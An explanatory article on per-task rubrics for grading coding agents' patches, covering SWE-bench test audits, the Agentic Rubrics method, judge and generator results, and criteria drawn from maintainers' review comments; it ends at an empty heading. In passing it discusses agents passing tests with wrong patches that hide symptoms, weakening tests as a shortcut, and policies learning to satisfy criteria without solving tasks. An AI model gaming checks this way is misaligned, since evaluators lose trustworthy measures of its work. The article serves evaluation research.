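# Per-task grading rubrics for software agents, written from issues, specifications and reviewer feedback

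## What a per-task rubric is and why tests are not enough

A per-task rubric is a checklist for grading attempts at one software task. Each entry, called a criterion, states one thing that a good solution should do or avoid, and has a weight that reflects its importance. A language model, called the judge, reads an AI agent's code change and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score is the weighted share of criteria met. The criteria can come from the bug report, reviewers' comments or a requirements document, and often another model, called the rubric generator, writes them. Automated tests are still the usual way to grade coding agents, but the findings of audits of those tests have prompted much of the interest in rubrics.

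### Issues, patches and designated tests

Software teams keep a project's code and its change history in a repository. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, a short written report that other people can answer. A developer then edits the code and submits the edits as a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the project. The edits are called a patch, which developers usually read as a diff, a list of removed and added lines. Before merging the patch, the project's maintainers leave review comments, in which they may ask for a different name, object to a side effect or point out a forgotten case. A coding agent is a language model with tools for searching a repository, editing files and running commands, so it can turn an issue into a patch on its own.

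SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for software agents, takes each task from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix. The pull request that fixed the issue also contained tests, small programs that run the code and check the result. Some of them fail on the old code and pass after the fix. The benchmark adds tests that pass both before and after the fix, to catch patches that break something else. These two groups of tests are the designated tests. The agent never sees them, and its candidate patch resolves the task only if all of them pass. The change that the human developers accepted is the reference patch. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks, which OpenAI released in August 2024 after professional developers had screened the original collection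 for unfair tasks.

### The rubric score

For a rubric with n criteria, the score is

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ), or in short S = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢ is the judge's verdict on it, 1 for met and 0 for unmet. S therefore lies between 0 and 1. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, use weights of 1 for nice-to-have, 2 for important and 3 for must-have. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, keep that scale and hide the weights from the judge, so that they cannot sway its verdicts.

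Suppose a program gives up on every network request after ten seconds, and a user opens an issue asking for a configurable timeout. The program makes requests from two places in its code ("call sites"), one for downloads and one for uploads. An agent adds the setting and applies it to downloads but overlooks uploads.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program reads the timeout from its settings | 3 | met | 3 |
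| Without a setting, the timeout stays at ten seconds | 3 | met | 3 |
| The setting applies at both call sites | 2 | unmet | 0 |
| The patch touches no unrelated files | 1 | met | 1 |
| The documentation describes the setting | 1 | met | 1 |
| Total | 10 | | 8 |

The patch scores 8/10, or 0.8. Suppose the project's only new test sets the timeout to one second and starts a download from a stalled server. The patch would pass, and a benchmark built on that test would count the task as resolved.

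For Gerek and colleagues, a score of 0.8 means that the patch satisfies an estimated 80% of the requirements the rubric happened to sample, weighted by importance. It does not mean that the patch has an 80% chance of passing the tests or that 80% of the work is done, and it is comparable only with scores from the same rubric. The patch in the example fixes nothing for a user whose uploads keep timing out. An empty patch would earn 0.4 because it keeps the default and touches no unrelated files. Criteria that forbid damage are worth having, but an agent can satisfy them without solving the problem.

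### Why the criteria have to be specific

A generic rubric is a fixed list of criteria that an evaluator applies to every task. It might include the item "the code is correct and readable". A judge using it to grade the timeout patch would have to work out on its own what correctness requires, including that there is a second call site. If the judge overlooks the upload code, as the agent did, it marks the item as met. If it notices the problem, it marks the item as unmet, and the patch loses all credit for correctness without the verdict showing where the defect is. With the criterion about both call sites, the judge can check for this defect directly, and a reader can see what went wrong.

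Some evidence for this comes from outside professional software. In *Rubric Is All You Need*, Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025) had language models grade 230 student programs and found that rubrics specific to each question judged program logic better than general ones. One of their rubrics divides a Java exercise about reading cricket players from a file into nine steps worth one mark each. A student who created the list in a way Java does not allow lost the first mark and kept the other eight. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions. A fixed list of items such as "response is concise" gave worse results than a separate rubric for each question, which they attributed to the fixed list missing requirements and typical mistakes.

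Neither experiment involved a patch to a large repository. The case for specific criteria should be even stronger there, because many of the constraints on a correct patch are in code that the issue doesn't mention. For this reason, Raghavendra and colleagues have an agent read the repository's code before it writes the rubric.

### What the score is for

To measure agents, an evaluator collects scores over many tasks and compares models or products, perhaps on a company's own repositories, which is the use Gerek and colleagues chiefly have in mind. Because an agent's attempts vary, best-of-K selection has the agent try the same task K times (16 in the experiments of Raghavendra and colleagues), has the judge score each patch, and keeps the highest-scoring one. These scores only need to rank attempts at one task correctly, whereas comparing agents across tasks requires scores that mean roughly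 the same thing on each task. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward. The model being trained, called the policy, makes many attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Gunjal and colleagues used the weighted formula in this way and observed that a pass-or-fail reward is equivalent to a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1.

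Tests can serve all of these uses too. Their great advantage over a judge reading a diff is that they run the code. If they reliably distinguished good patches from bad ones, rubrics would mainly be a convenience for projects without a working test environment.

### Tests that reject correct patches

A developer writes tests to check one change, usually when that change already exists, and a benchmark then applies them to every other way of solving the problem. In the task scikit-learn-14520, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument. The designated test passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning with an exact wording, which the developers had settled on while discussing the pull request. An agent that sees only the issue has almost no chance of guessing that wording.

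OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified to filter out tasks with unfair tests or vague issue descriptions. It had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks, three per task, and dropped any task in which at least one reviewer saw a serious problem. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might fail valid solutions and 38.3% for vague issue descriptions. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks.

The strict screening still missed many defects. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the problems they reported. The reviewers found material defects in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

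The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had what OpenAI calls narrow tests, which enforce implementation details that the task leaves open. In pylint-4551, the task is to make a diagram-drawing tool show Python type hints. The reference patch adds a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. If another patch draws the right diagrams but has no function with that name, the tests crash at the import, before they check any diagrams.

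Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check functionality that the description does not mention. The pull request behind sympy-18199 fixed three separate issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the task description covers only one, a missing root at zero. Models often fixed only that issue and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had assorted faults.

The figure of 59.4% is often quoted without its denominator of 138 tasks. The auditors looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a task with an unfair test is very likely to be among those. Gerek and colleagues rightly say that the rate cannot be applied to the whole benchmark. If the reviewers judged correctly, the minimum for the whole benchmark is 82 tasks (59.4% of 138), about 16% of the 500.

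OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as the replacement. It retracted that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. In one audit, software agents working with a researcher flagged 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. In another, a separate group of engineers, with five assigned to each task, flagged 249 (34.1%). Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI did not publish either audit's task-by-task verdicts, so outsiders cannot review them.

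The July audit also renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The second name places the fault in the description instead of the test. Both names are fair. The extra behaviour in a wide test may well be something the maintainers wanted but never wrote in the issue. If so, a rubric drawn from the issue alone will omit it too. Review comments are one place to look for such requirements, and the evaluation group METR has studied maintainers' objections to agents' patches.

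### Tests that accept wrong patches

Narrow and wide tests make agents look worse than they are, but tests can also be too easy. The July audit added a category for this, low-coverage tests, which let an incomplete fix through. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the agent-assisted review, so even careful reviewers disagree about how common it is. The best models passed 80.3% of these tasks, which they could do only by passing a fair number of the broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of those passes. Others could be explained by leakage, where a model has had access to information it should not have, such as the published fix.

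Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for wrong patches by strengthening the tests. A language model wrote extra tests for code near each reference patch, produced subtly faulty versions of the patch that still passed, and then wrote tests to catch those. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. In django-10973, for example, the code must hand a database password to another program as text. The original test tries only a password that is already text, so 25 patches that omit the conversion pass, although they would fail on a password stored as a number.

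*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used formal specifications of the same 500 tasks and found counterexamples to about a quarter of the test-passing patches by Claude Opus 4.8. These rates are probably somewhat high, because both teams relied on the reference patch to decide what behaviour was correct, and an acceptable patch can differ from it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that additional tests expose missed faults but can also reject valid alternatives. The django-10973 example holds regardless of that dispute. As in the timeout example, the test exercises one case and the defect is in another.

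In training, both kinds of error affect what the policy learns as well as distorting rankings. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that the policy learns to write more patches like the wrong ones that pass and to avoid correct ones that fail.

A rubric can catch errors that the tests miss, but it may also deduct points for the wrong reasons. The issue in django-14122 is a request for the Django web framework to stop adding a table's default sort fields to the grouping of database queries. One candidate patch also removed sort fields that a programmer had requested explicitly, yet it passed every designated test. The rubric of Gerek and colleagues had a criterion for explicit sorting, which the judge marked unmet, and the patch scored 0.083 against 0.958 for the reference patch. Most of that gap came from other criteria. Some required the reference patch's mechanism,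 which is over-specification, the rubric's equivalent of a narrow test. On others the judge made a rating error, faulting the patch for behaviour it had preserved. The patch deserved a low score, but a correct patch with a different mechanism would also have lost points on the over-specified criteria.

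## Criteria written from the issue and the code before the fix

A rubric can draw on the issue text and the current code, which both exist before anyone fixes the bug. Such a rubric needs no tests, reviewers or finished fix, so a team could have one for any open issue. In January 2026, Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI published Agentic Rubrics, a method that grades patches without running any code. Much of the later work builds on it.

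### How the agent writes the rubric

The rubric generator is Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in SWE-agent, a standard framework for coding agents. It works in the repository as it stood just before the fix. It can read the existing code and tests, but it cannot see the designated tests, the reference patch or the version history, which would contain the fix.

The prompt tells the agent to act as an expert code reviewer and not to solve the task. The agent finds and reads the code that the issue concerns, works out what a solution would have to do, and notes how the project organises its code. It then writes its criteria to `rubrics.yaml` and checks that the file parses. It has 30 turns in total, with one tool call per turn.

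The criteria fall under four headings, which the researchers call axes.

| Axis | Number of criteria | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| File change | 4–8 | The patch edits the right places, changes enough to fix the problem and leaves other code alone |
| Spec alignment | 3–6 | The patch does what the issue requires |
| Integrity | 3–6 | The patch takes no shortcuts, such as weakening tests, and avoids mass renaming or new dependencies |
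| Runtime | 3–6 | As far as a reader can tell, the code will behave as intended when it runs |

A rubric that follows the prompt therefore has between 13 and 26 criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. Every criterion must check one thing, and no two may score the same behaviour. Each must also name exact files, functions or strings, because the judge is given only the issue, the patch and the rubric.

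The judge is GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting. It does not see the record of how the coding agent reached its patch, because earlier work found that an agent's stated reasoning can sway a verifier. If the generator fails to produce a valid file, every attempt at that task scores zero, so the rubric cannot help choose between them. This happened on 2.2% of tasks with Sonnet 4.5 as the generator.

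### The rubric for matplotlib-26291

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing plots. In the task matplotlib-26291, the program crashes when a user adds an inset (a small plot inside a larger one) and saves the figure with the "tight" option, which trims empty margins. To place the inset, Matplotlib calls a locator, an object that calculates the inset's position and size. The locator uses a renderer, the component that does the drawing. During a tight save, Matplotlib calls the locator without a renderer. The locator then tries to get one through its link to the figure, but nothing has set that link.

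A candidate patch by the open-weight model Qwen3-32B makes the locator return a box of zero width and height whenever the renderer is missing. This stops the crash, and the patch passes all the designated tests. However, the tight layout now ignores the inset, so the inset is in the wrong place in the saved figure.

Sonnet 4.5 wrote 22 criteria for this task. Nine appear below in shortened form, labeled by axis (FC for file change, SA for spec alignment, I for integrity and R for runtime).

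| Label | Criterion | Does the patch meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| FC1 | Sets `self.figure` in the locator before measuring the inset | no |
| FC3 | Takes `self.figure` from `ax.figure` before measuring the inset | no |
| FC4 | Leaves the locator's parent class unchanged | yes |
| SA1 | Stops the crash described in the issue | yes |
| SA4 | Works for insets with absolute and with relative sizes | no |
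| SA5 | Works when the user saves with the tight option | no |
| I2 | Keeps the parameters of the public `inset_axes` function | yes |
| R3 | Lets existing code that uses insets work as before | no |
| R4 | Keeps insets at the correct position and size | no |

Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the patch's low score to SA4, SA5, R3 and R4. The other answers in the table come from reading the diff. The patch deserved to lose marks because it hides the symptom and spoils the picture, but it lost them four times for the same defect, despite the instruction against double scoring.

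FC1 and FC3 are also near-duplicates, but their more serious fault is that they prescribe one way of repairing the crash. In Matplotlib 3.10.7, the locator in *inset_locator.py* gets a renderer from the figure when it has none, and it never sets `self.figure`. The project's own code would therefore fail both criteria as Sonnet 4.5 worded them. Using GPT-5 as a classifier, the researchers found that over-specified criteria like these were one of the main low-value types.

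FC1 and FC3, the two bad criteria, do less harm than they appear to when the rubric is used to select among patches. A correct patch written like Matplotlib's own code would fail both, but the zero-size box fails them too, and only the correct patch meets the four criteria about the inset's appearance, so it would still rank higher. The two bad criteria could reverse the order only if a wrong patch set `self.figure` as prescribed and gained more from that than it lost on other criteria.

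### Choosing among 16 attempts

To test the method, Raghavendra and colleagues had two open-weight models each attempt all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 16 times. The models were Qwen3-32B, a general model, and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a model specialised for programming. For each task, a selection method picked one of the 16 patches, and the researchers counted how often the chosen patch passed the designated tests.

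They compared the rubric with four other methods:

- Self-consistency picks the patch whose text is most similar, on average, to the other 15.
- The patch classifier is a GPT-5 judge that reads the issue and the patch and estimates whether the patch is correct.
- For agent-written tests, Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a script with at least ten test cases, which the researchers run on each patch.
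- For proxy-patch similarity, Sonnet 4.5 solves the task itself, and GPT-5 rates each attempt from 1 to 5 by comparing it with that solution.

| Selection method | Qwen3-32B, % resolved | Qwen3-Coder, % resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Self-consistency | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Agent-written tests | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Proxy-patch similarity | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Patch classifier | 37.1 | 50.2 |
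| Agentic rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Oracle | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The oracle uses the designated tests to pick a passing patch whenever the 16 include one, so no selection method can beat it. The rubric closed 63% of the gap between random choice and the oracle for Qwen3-32B and 56% for Qwen3-Coder, while the patch classifier closed 50% and 41%.

The rubric beat the classifier by 3.5 and 4.0 points, a difference of 20 tasks or fewer out of 500. The researchers give a margin of about ±2.2 points for the rubric's 54.2%, which is the standard error expected with 500 tasks. All the methods chose from the same patches, so their results should be partly correlated, and the rubric came first for both models. The advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

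This measure also has the weaknesses of the designated tests. It counts the zero-size-box patch as a success, so a rubric that leads to the choice of a better patch for that task gets no extra credit. A rubric even loses a point if it leads to the choice of a correct patch that a narrow test rejects.

### Why tests and a proxy patch did worse

Sonnet 4.5 explored the repository for three of these methods, but only the rubric beat the classifier, which never looked at the repository. Evidently, an agent with access to the code must still turn what it learns into something that can tell 16 attempts apart.

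A test script has to run before it can distinguish good patches from bad ones. The agent must import the right modules, set up whatever the code needs and predict the exact behaviour of a fix that doesn't exist yet. If the agent gets any of these wrong, the test may fail for good and bad patches alike. If it writes only easy cases, most attempts pass and the choice among them is random. A plain-language criterion needs no setup, and it can state a requirement, such as an inset keeping its position, without specifying the pixel values a test would have to compare.

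A different weakness of the proxy patch is that there are usually several ways to fix a bug, so a correct attempt can look quite unlike Sonnet 4.5's. The judge is told to look for functional equivalence, but it has only a finished solution to compare with and must infer which details matter. When the proxy is wrong, similarity to it is misleading. The rating scale is also coarse. With 16 attempts and five possible ratings, at least four attempts must share a rating, while a rubric with some 20 weighted criteria can produce many more distinct scores. *Agentic Rubrics*, a blog post about the work (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of two patches that meet 18 and 15 of 22 criteria but might look identical on a list of five.

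These explanations fit the results, although the experiment did not isolate any of them. Tests do seem to contribute something that rubrics lack, because combining the scores from agent-written tests and rubrics led to better selections than using either alone. We would expect this if running the code exposes some mistakes that a reader of the diff overlooks.

### What reading the repository adds

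The judge sees only the issue, the diff with a few lines around each change, and the criteria, so the criteria must include any other fact about the repository that matters to the verdict. This is the main argument for having the rubric generator explore the repository before writing the criteria.

Raghavendra and colleagues illustrate the effect of code access with pairs of criteria that Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the same tasks with and without it. One task concerned markup for keyboard shortcuts in a documentation tool. Without access, the model wrote a criterion requiring the patch to modify the file "that contains HTML generation logic" for that markup. This doesn't identify the file, so the judge has to guess from the diff. With access, the model searched for the relevant code and named the class `KeyboardTransform` in `transforms.py`, which the judge can look for.

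To measure the benefit of exploring the code, the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 write a full set of rubrics from the issue text alone. Best-of-16 results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. Subtracting these from the main results gives 36.6% and 52.8%. For Qwen3-32B, a rubric written without the code was slightly worse than the plain classifier, so the whole advantage came from exploration. For Qwen3-Coder, such a rubric still beat the classifier by 2.6 points, so most of the advantage came from having a task-specific checklist. The researchers call exploration essential, which is too strong for the Qwen3-Coder result.

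Two later experiments with other kinds of verifier also found modest gains. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) had models decide whether each of 200 patches was equivalent to the reference patch, without running either. When the models could explore the repository, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 84.5%, but the stronger Claude Opus 4.5's rose only from 86.0% to 87.0%. Accuracy rose further, to 91.5% and 93.0% respectively, when the prompt also made the models state their premises and trace what the code would do in each test. This prevents mistakes like one in the paper about a Django patch that calls a function named `format`. The function is easily mistaken for Python's built-in one, but the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, so the patch crashes.

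*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) moves the exploration from the writing stage to the grading stage. Its verifier draws up a few questions about the task, sends agents into the repository to answer them, and then judges the patch. The verifier's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 78.3% with no questions to 81.0% with four, and more questions brought no further gain. Exploring at this stage lets the agents investigate code that a rubric's author had no reason to expect in a patch, but they must explore again for every patch, whereas a rubric can be reused for all attempts at a task. Both of these verifiers also see the reference patch, which the generator in Agentic Rubrics does not, so their gains may not carry over exactly to Agentic Rubrics.

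Grounding the criteria in the code can make them too specific. Another pair in the comparison by Raghavendra and colleagues concerns a parser that has to handle relational operators such as "less than". The version written without access to the code is vague about where the change belongs. The grounded version requires a new method named `visit_Compare` in a particular class, which is easy to check, but a working patch could handle comparisons elsewhere or under another name. Requiring exact names in the prompt makes the verdicts more consistent but also makes over-specification more likely.

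### Strong generators and modest judges

The pass rate of the selected patches depended heavily on which model wrote the rubrics. The Qwen3-Coder attempts and the GPT-5 judge stayed the same throughout. About 54% of the selected patches passed with rubrics by Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, compared with about 45% with rubrics by Qwen3-Coder or Meta's Code World Model and about 43% with rubrics by Qwen3-32B. The patch classifier reached 50.2% without any rubric, so using a weak model's rubrics gave worse results than using the classifier alone.

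Part of the problem was that Qwen3-32B produced a valid rubric file for only 74.6% of tasks. Its criteria must also have been worse than Sonnet 4.5's. If its valid rubrics had been as good and the selector had chosen at random for the other tasks, the result would have been higher, at about 50%.

It is harder to say why they were worse. Sonnet 4.5 averaged more than 20 criteria per task, about twice as many as Qwen3-32B, and the researchers suggest that longer rubrics separate attempts more finely. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote much shorter rubrics and did equally well. Human-written reference patches averaged 0.82 under Sonnet 4.5's rubrics and only 0.67 under Qwen3-32B's, which suggests that its criteria often required the wrong things. Yet the same patches averaged 0.80 under Qwen3-Coder's rubrics, which were also poor at selecting among attempts. A rubric also has to give wrong patches low scores,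 which lenient criteria fail to do.

The judge's strength made little difference. With Sonnet 4.5's rubrics and the Qwen3-Coder attempts, the smaller GPT-5-mini reached 52.6%, while GPT-5 reached 54.2%, 54.3% and 55.0% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The 2.4-point spread barely exceeds the margin of error. The generator has already done the hard part, identifying what matters, and checking a single concrete statement against a diff is fairly easy. However, all four judges came from the GPT-5 family, and a much weaker judge might do worse.

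Verdicts were also mostly stable. The researchers took 100 criteria written by Sonnet 4.5 and 100 by Qwen3-32B, had GPT-5 grade each criterion five times on the same patch, and called a criterion flaky if its five verdicts were not all the same. Two of Sonnet 4.5's criteria (2%) and nine of Qwen3-32B's (9%) were flaky, though with such small counts the true rates could be noticeably different. Even at 2%, about a third of 20-criterion rubrics would contain at least one flaky criterion, assuming each criterion's flakiness is independent of the others'. A single changed verdict typically moves the score by only about 0.05, however. Repeated grading also cannot reveal an error that the judge makes every time.

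### Training a small model to write rubrics

Because weak rubric generators hurt results so much, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 2,000 records of Sonnet 4.5 exploring repositories and writing rubrics. This is a form of distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The fine-tuned model made fewer formatting errors, and its rubrics resembled Sonnet's in length and structure. Using its rubrics to select patches also gave better results than using the original model's.

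The baseline was another copy of Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned as a patch classifier on 4,696 patches that tests had labelled right or wrong. The rubric writer substantially outperformed it. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because in the paper's standard setup GPT-5 scores patches against the written criteria, while the classifier judges patches without help from another model. The result is good evidence that a small model can learn to write useful rubrics, but weaker evidence that it is better used for writing rubrics than for judging patches, since nobody compared the two with equally strong judges.

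### What it costs

Writing a rubric with Sonnet 4.5 cost $0.245 on average, and grading one patch cost $0.003. For 16 attempts the total is $0.293 per task, not counting the cost of producing the attempts. Agent-written tests came to $0.515 and proxy-patch similarity to $0.736. The proxy patch is expensive because the agent has to solve the whole task. The researchers allowed it 50 turns after 30 proved too few. Gerek and colleagues paid almost the same for their rubrics at August and September 2026 prices, with medians of $0.25 to write one and $0.005 to grade a patch.

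Nearly all of the cost comes from writing the rubric. A developer with one patch to check pays about 25 cents for a single score, but a laboratory that grades hundreds of attempts at the same task spreads the writing cost across them and pays little more per score than the price of running the judge.

### Stronger models and later extensions

The experiments tested only selection among finished attempts. Raghavendra and colleagues left training to future work, where a policy might learn to satisfy the criteria without solving the task. Later projects have extended the method. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), for example, uses issue-specific rubrics to reward an agent's steps as well as its edits. Gerek and colleagues reused the judge's prompt unchanged to measure patches, and addressed over-specification by telling the generator to write only criteria that any correct implementation could satisfy. None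 of these projects repeats the best-of-16 comparison with newer models.

Such a repetition would be valuable because every model in the original experiment dates from 2025 and the rubric generator was a much better programmer than the models it was helping. Someone who only wanted a good patch could have asked Sonnet 4.5 to write it, as the researchers did for their proxy patches. Using a stronger model to write rubrics makes more sense for supervising or training a smaller one. The strongest models have no stronger model to write their rubrics, and the closest evidence on that situation is discouraging. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the rubrics for its own attempts, the result was about 45%, which was better than random choice (39.6%) but worse than self-consistency (47.6%), a method that needs no judge. A stronger model might be a better critic of its own work, but these experiments don't show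 whether it would be.

There is also less to gain from selecting among stronger models' attempts. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) chose among three such attempts on SWE-bench Verified, using the same criteria for every task. The attempts passed 76.1% of the time on average, and an oracle would have reached 84.4%. Their verifier reached 78.2%, about a quarter of the available improvement. The gap of 8.3 points between average and oracle compares with 26 to 29 points for the two Qwen3 models, although part of the difference comes from having three attempts instead of 16. A per-task rubric might recover more of the gap than fixed criteria did, but it would have to tell apart patches that mostly look right. That calls for criteria about subtle behaviour more than about which files an agent edited.

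## Criteria drawn from code review and maintainers' objections

An issue describes a problem but rarely specifies what kind of fix the maintainers will accept. Maintainers reveal much of this only when they object to something in a patch during review, so their objections can supply criteria that a rubric generator would struggle to find in the issue or the code. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers object to patches that pass the designated tests.

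### Passing the tests and being accepted

METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn, one from pytest and one from the documentation tool Sphinx. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to mergeable. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

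The maintainers also reviewed 47 reference patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68%. METR used this figure to adjust for the reviewers' strictness, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the designated tests after this adjustment, and about 35 points lower without it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

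METR sorted the objections into three main groups. Some patches did not fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly changed, but many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

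The maintainers also reviewed some patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks. They found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch, a far lower rate than in OpenAI's audit of persistently failed tasks, but 27 tasks is a small sample.

The agents had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to the review. Stronger models have since replaced all five. The most important result for rubrics may be that maintainers approved only 68% of the changes their own projects had already accepted. Some of their objections must therefore reflect one person's taste or a standard that has since changed. An objection is good evidence of a requirement, but a rubric's author still has to ask whether another maintainer would insist on it.

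### What reviewers ask for

Many review comments concern a project's unwritten conventions. For example, a PyTorch Lightning reviewer asked the author to replace the constant `IS_COLAB` with `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` because the rest of the code did it that way. Either version would work, and the difference would not appear in an issue.

Other comments limit the scope of a change or dispute its design. One contributor closed an AI-written pull request, apologized for its size and promised to split it into smaller ones. In a Microsoft project, a reviewer wanted every call to `GetAllPlatforms` in a file replaced by `GetIncludedPlatforms`. A rubric generator could find both functions by searching the repository, but it would have to infer which one the maintainers wanted in that file.

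In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) classified a sample of 340 review comments on agents' pull requests that were later merged. How easy the code would be to understand and change was the subject of 52.8% of comments by a project's main developers and 59.3% of those by occasional contributors. Faults in what the code did, the part that tests can check, were the subject of 24.9% and 18.3%, respectively.

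### From a comment to a criterion

No standard tool turns review threads into per-task rubrics, but several published systems do parts of the job. A pull request to python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chat bots, shows what the job involves. The library's function `check_keyboard_type` checks that an on-screen keyboard is a list of rows, each of which is a list of buttons. The pull request added a condition to reject keyboards with a further level of nesting. A reviewer pointed out that the new condition read the first button of the first row before checking that the rows were lists, so the input `[1]` would cause an exception.

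The first step is to collect the whole thread, including the comment, its replies, the lines the comment refers to, and the code before and after the author responded. A comment such as "same here" is useless without the surrounding lines.

The next step is to discard comments that are not objections. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) has a language model label comments by whether they describe something, request an action or ask for clarification. A comment can have more than one label, which is sensible because "why not use the existing function?" is a question and probably also a request. Replies can also resolve an objection. If the author had explained that an earlier function already checked the rows, and the reviewer had agreed, the objection would no longer stand, but a filter that reads only the opening comment would keep it.

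Each remaining objection then needs a link to the commit that addressed it. The commit is evidence that the author accepted the point, and it shows one way of satisfying the reviewer. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) automates this matching for comments by review bots. A language model lists the bot's suggestions and the problems the developer later fixed, then pairs them up. Human experts agreed with 85.6% of 125 such decisions. A missing link is weaker evidence that the author rejected the point, because developers also put off suggestions they think are right.

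The last step is to restate the objection so that a judge can apply it to a patch that looks nothing like the original. For the keyboard comment, the wording could go through these versions:

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| The patch checks that the rows are lists before it reads `keyboard[0][0]` | Another patch may never read `keyboard[0][0]` |
| `check_keyboard_type([1])` returns `False` | Another patch may rename or replace that function |
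| A malformed keyboard such as `[1]` leads to the library's usual validation error, not to a crash inside the check | None: it applies to any patch for the task |

The last version keeps the reviewer's concern and drops the details of the code that prompted it. The rubric's author must still assign it a weight, usually by guessing, since reviewers seldom say how much an objection matters.

Rules drawn from review comments can easily be too general. Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, describe a team at Microsoft that turned accepted comments into standing instructions for its agents. One rule required agents always to dispose of a certain kind of object after use. A later rule, also based on experience, prohibited them from disposing of network clients that came from a shared factory. These clients were objects of the same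 kind, so the team had to narrow the first rule. Each rule included a reference to the comment behind it, which makes such a conflict easier to settle and would be just as useful in a rubric.

A language model that restates review comments may also add requirements. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, studied Kleene, a system at the company GA technologies that rewrites review threads as rules for later changes. For 12 rules, they examined the 56 clauses that Kleene's later comments had given as reasons. Only two were explicit in the original threads, 38 added conditions to something a reviewer had said, and 16 matched no passage. In one thread, the reviewer had only suggested a minimum and maximum length for a list of identifiers. The rule added an explanation about loops and outside calls that grow with the number of elements, and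 Kleene later used that explanation to criticise a notification inside a loop.

Such additions can be useful. Asada and colleagues gave a model ten code changes that each had a problem to report. It fully identified three of the problems with no guidance, eight with the unedited thread and all ten with the rule. In five further cases, an exception written into the rule applied, so the model should have requested no changes. It demanded a forbidden change in four of these cases with the thread and in two with the rule. The samples are too small to prove that rewriting helps, and the researchers chose rules with written exceptions. Still, the results suggest that a rubric's author could lose little by showing the judge the original thread alongside the criterion.

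Kleene's checks would not catch an over-specified rule. Before deploying a rule, the system confirms that it leads to a comment on the original change and on an invented example, but it never tests the rule on code that deserves no comment. The equivalent test for a per-task rubric would be to grade a few correct patches that solve the problem differently and see whether the new criterion fails any of them.

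### A list of one attempt's faults

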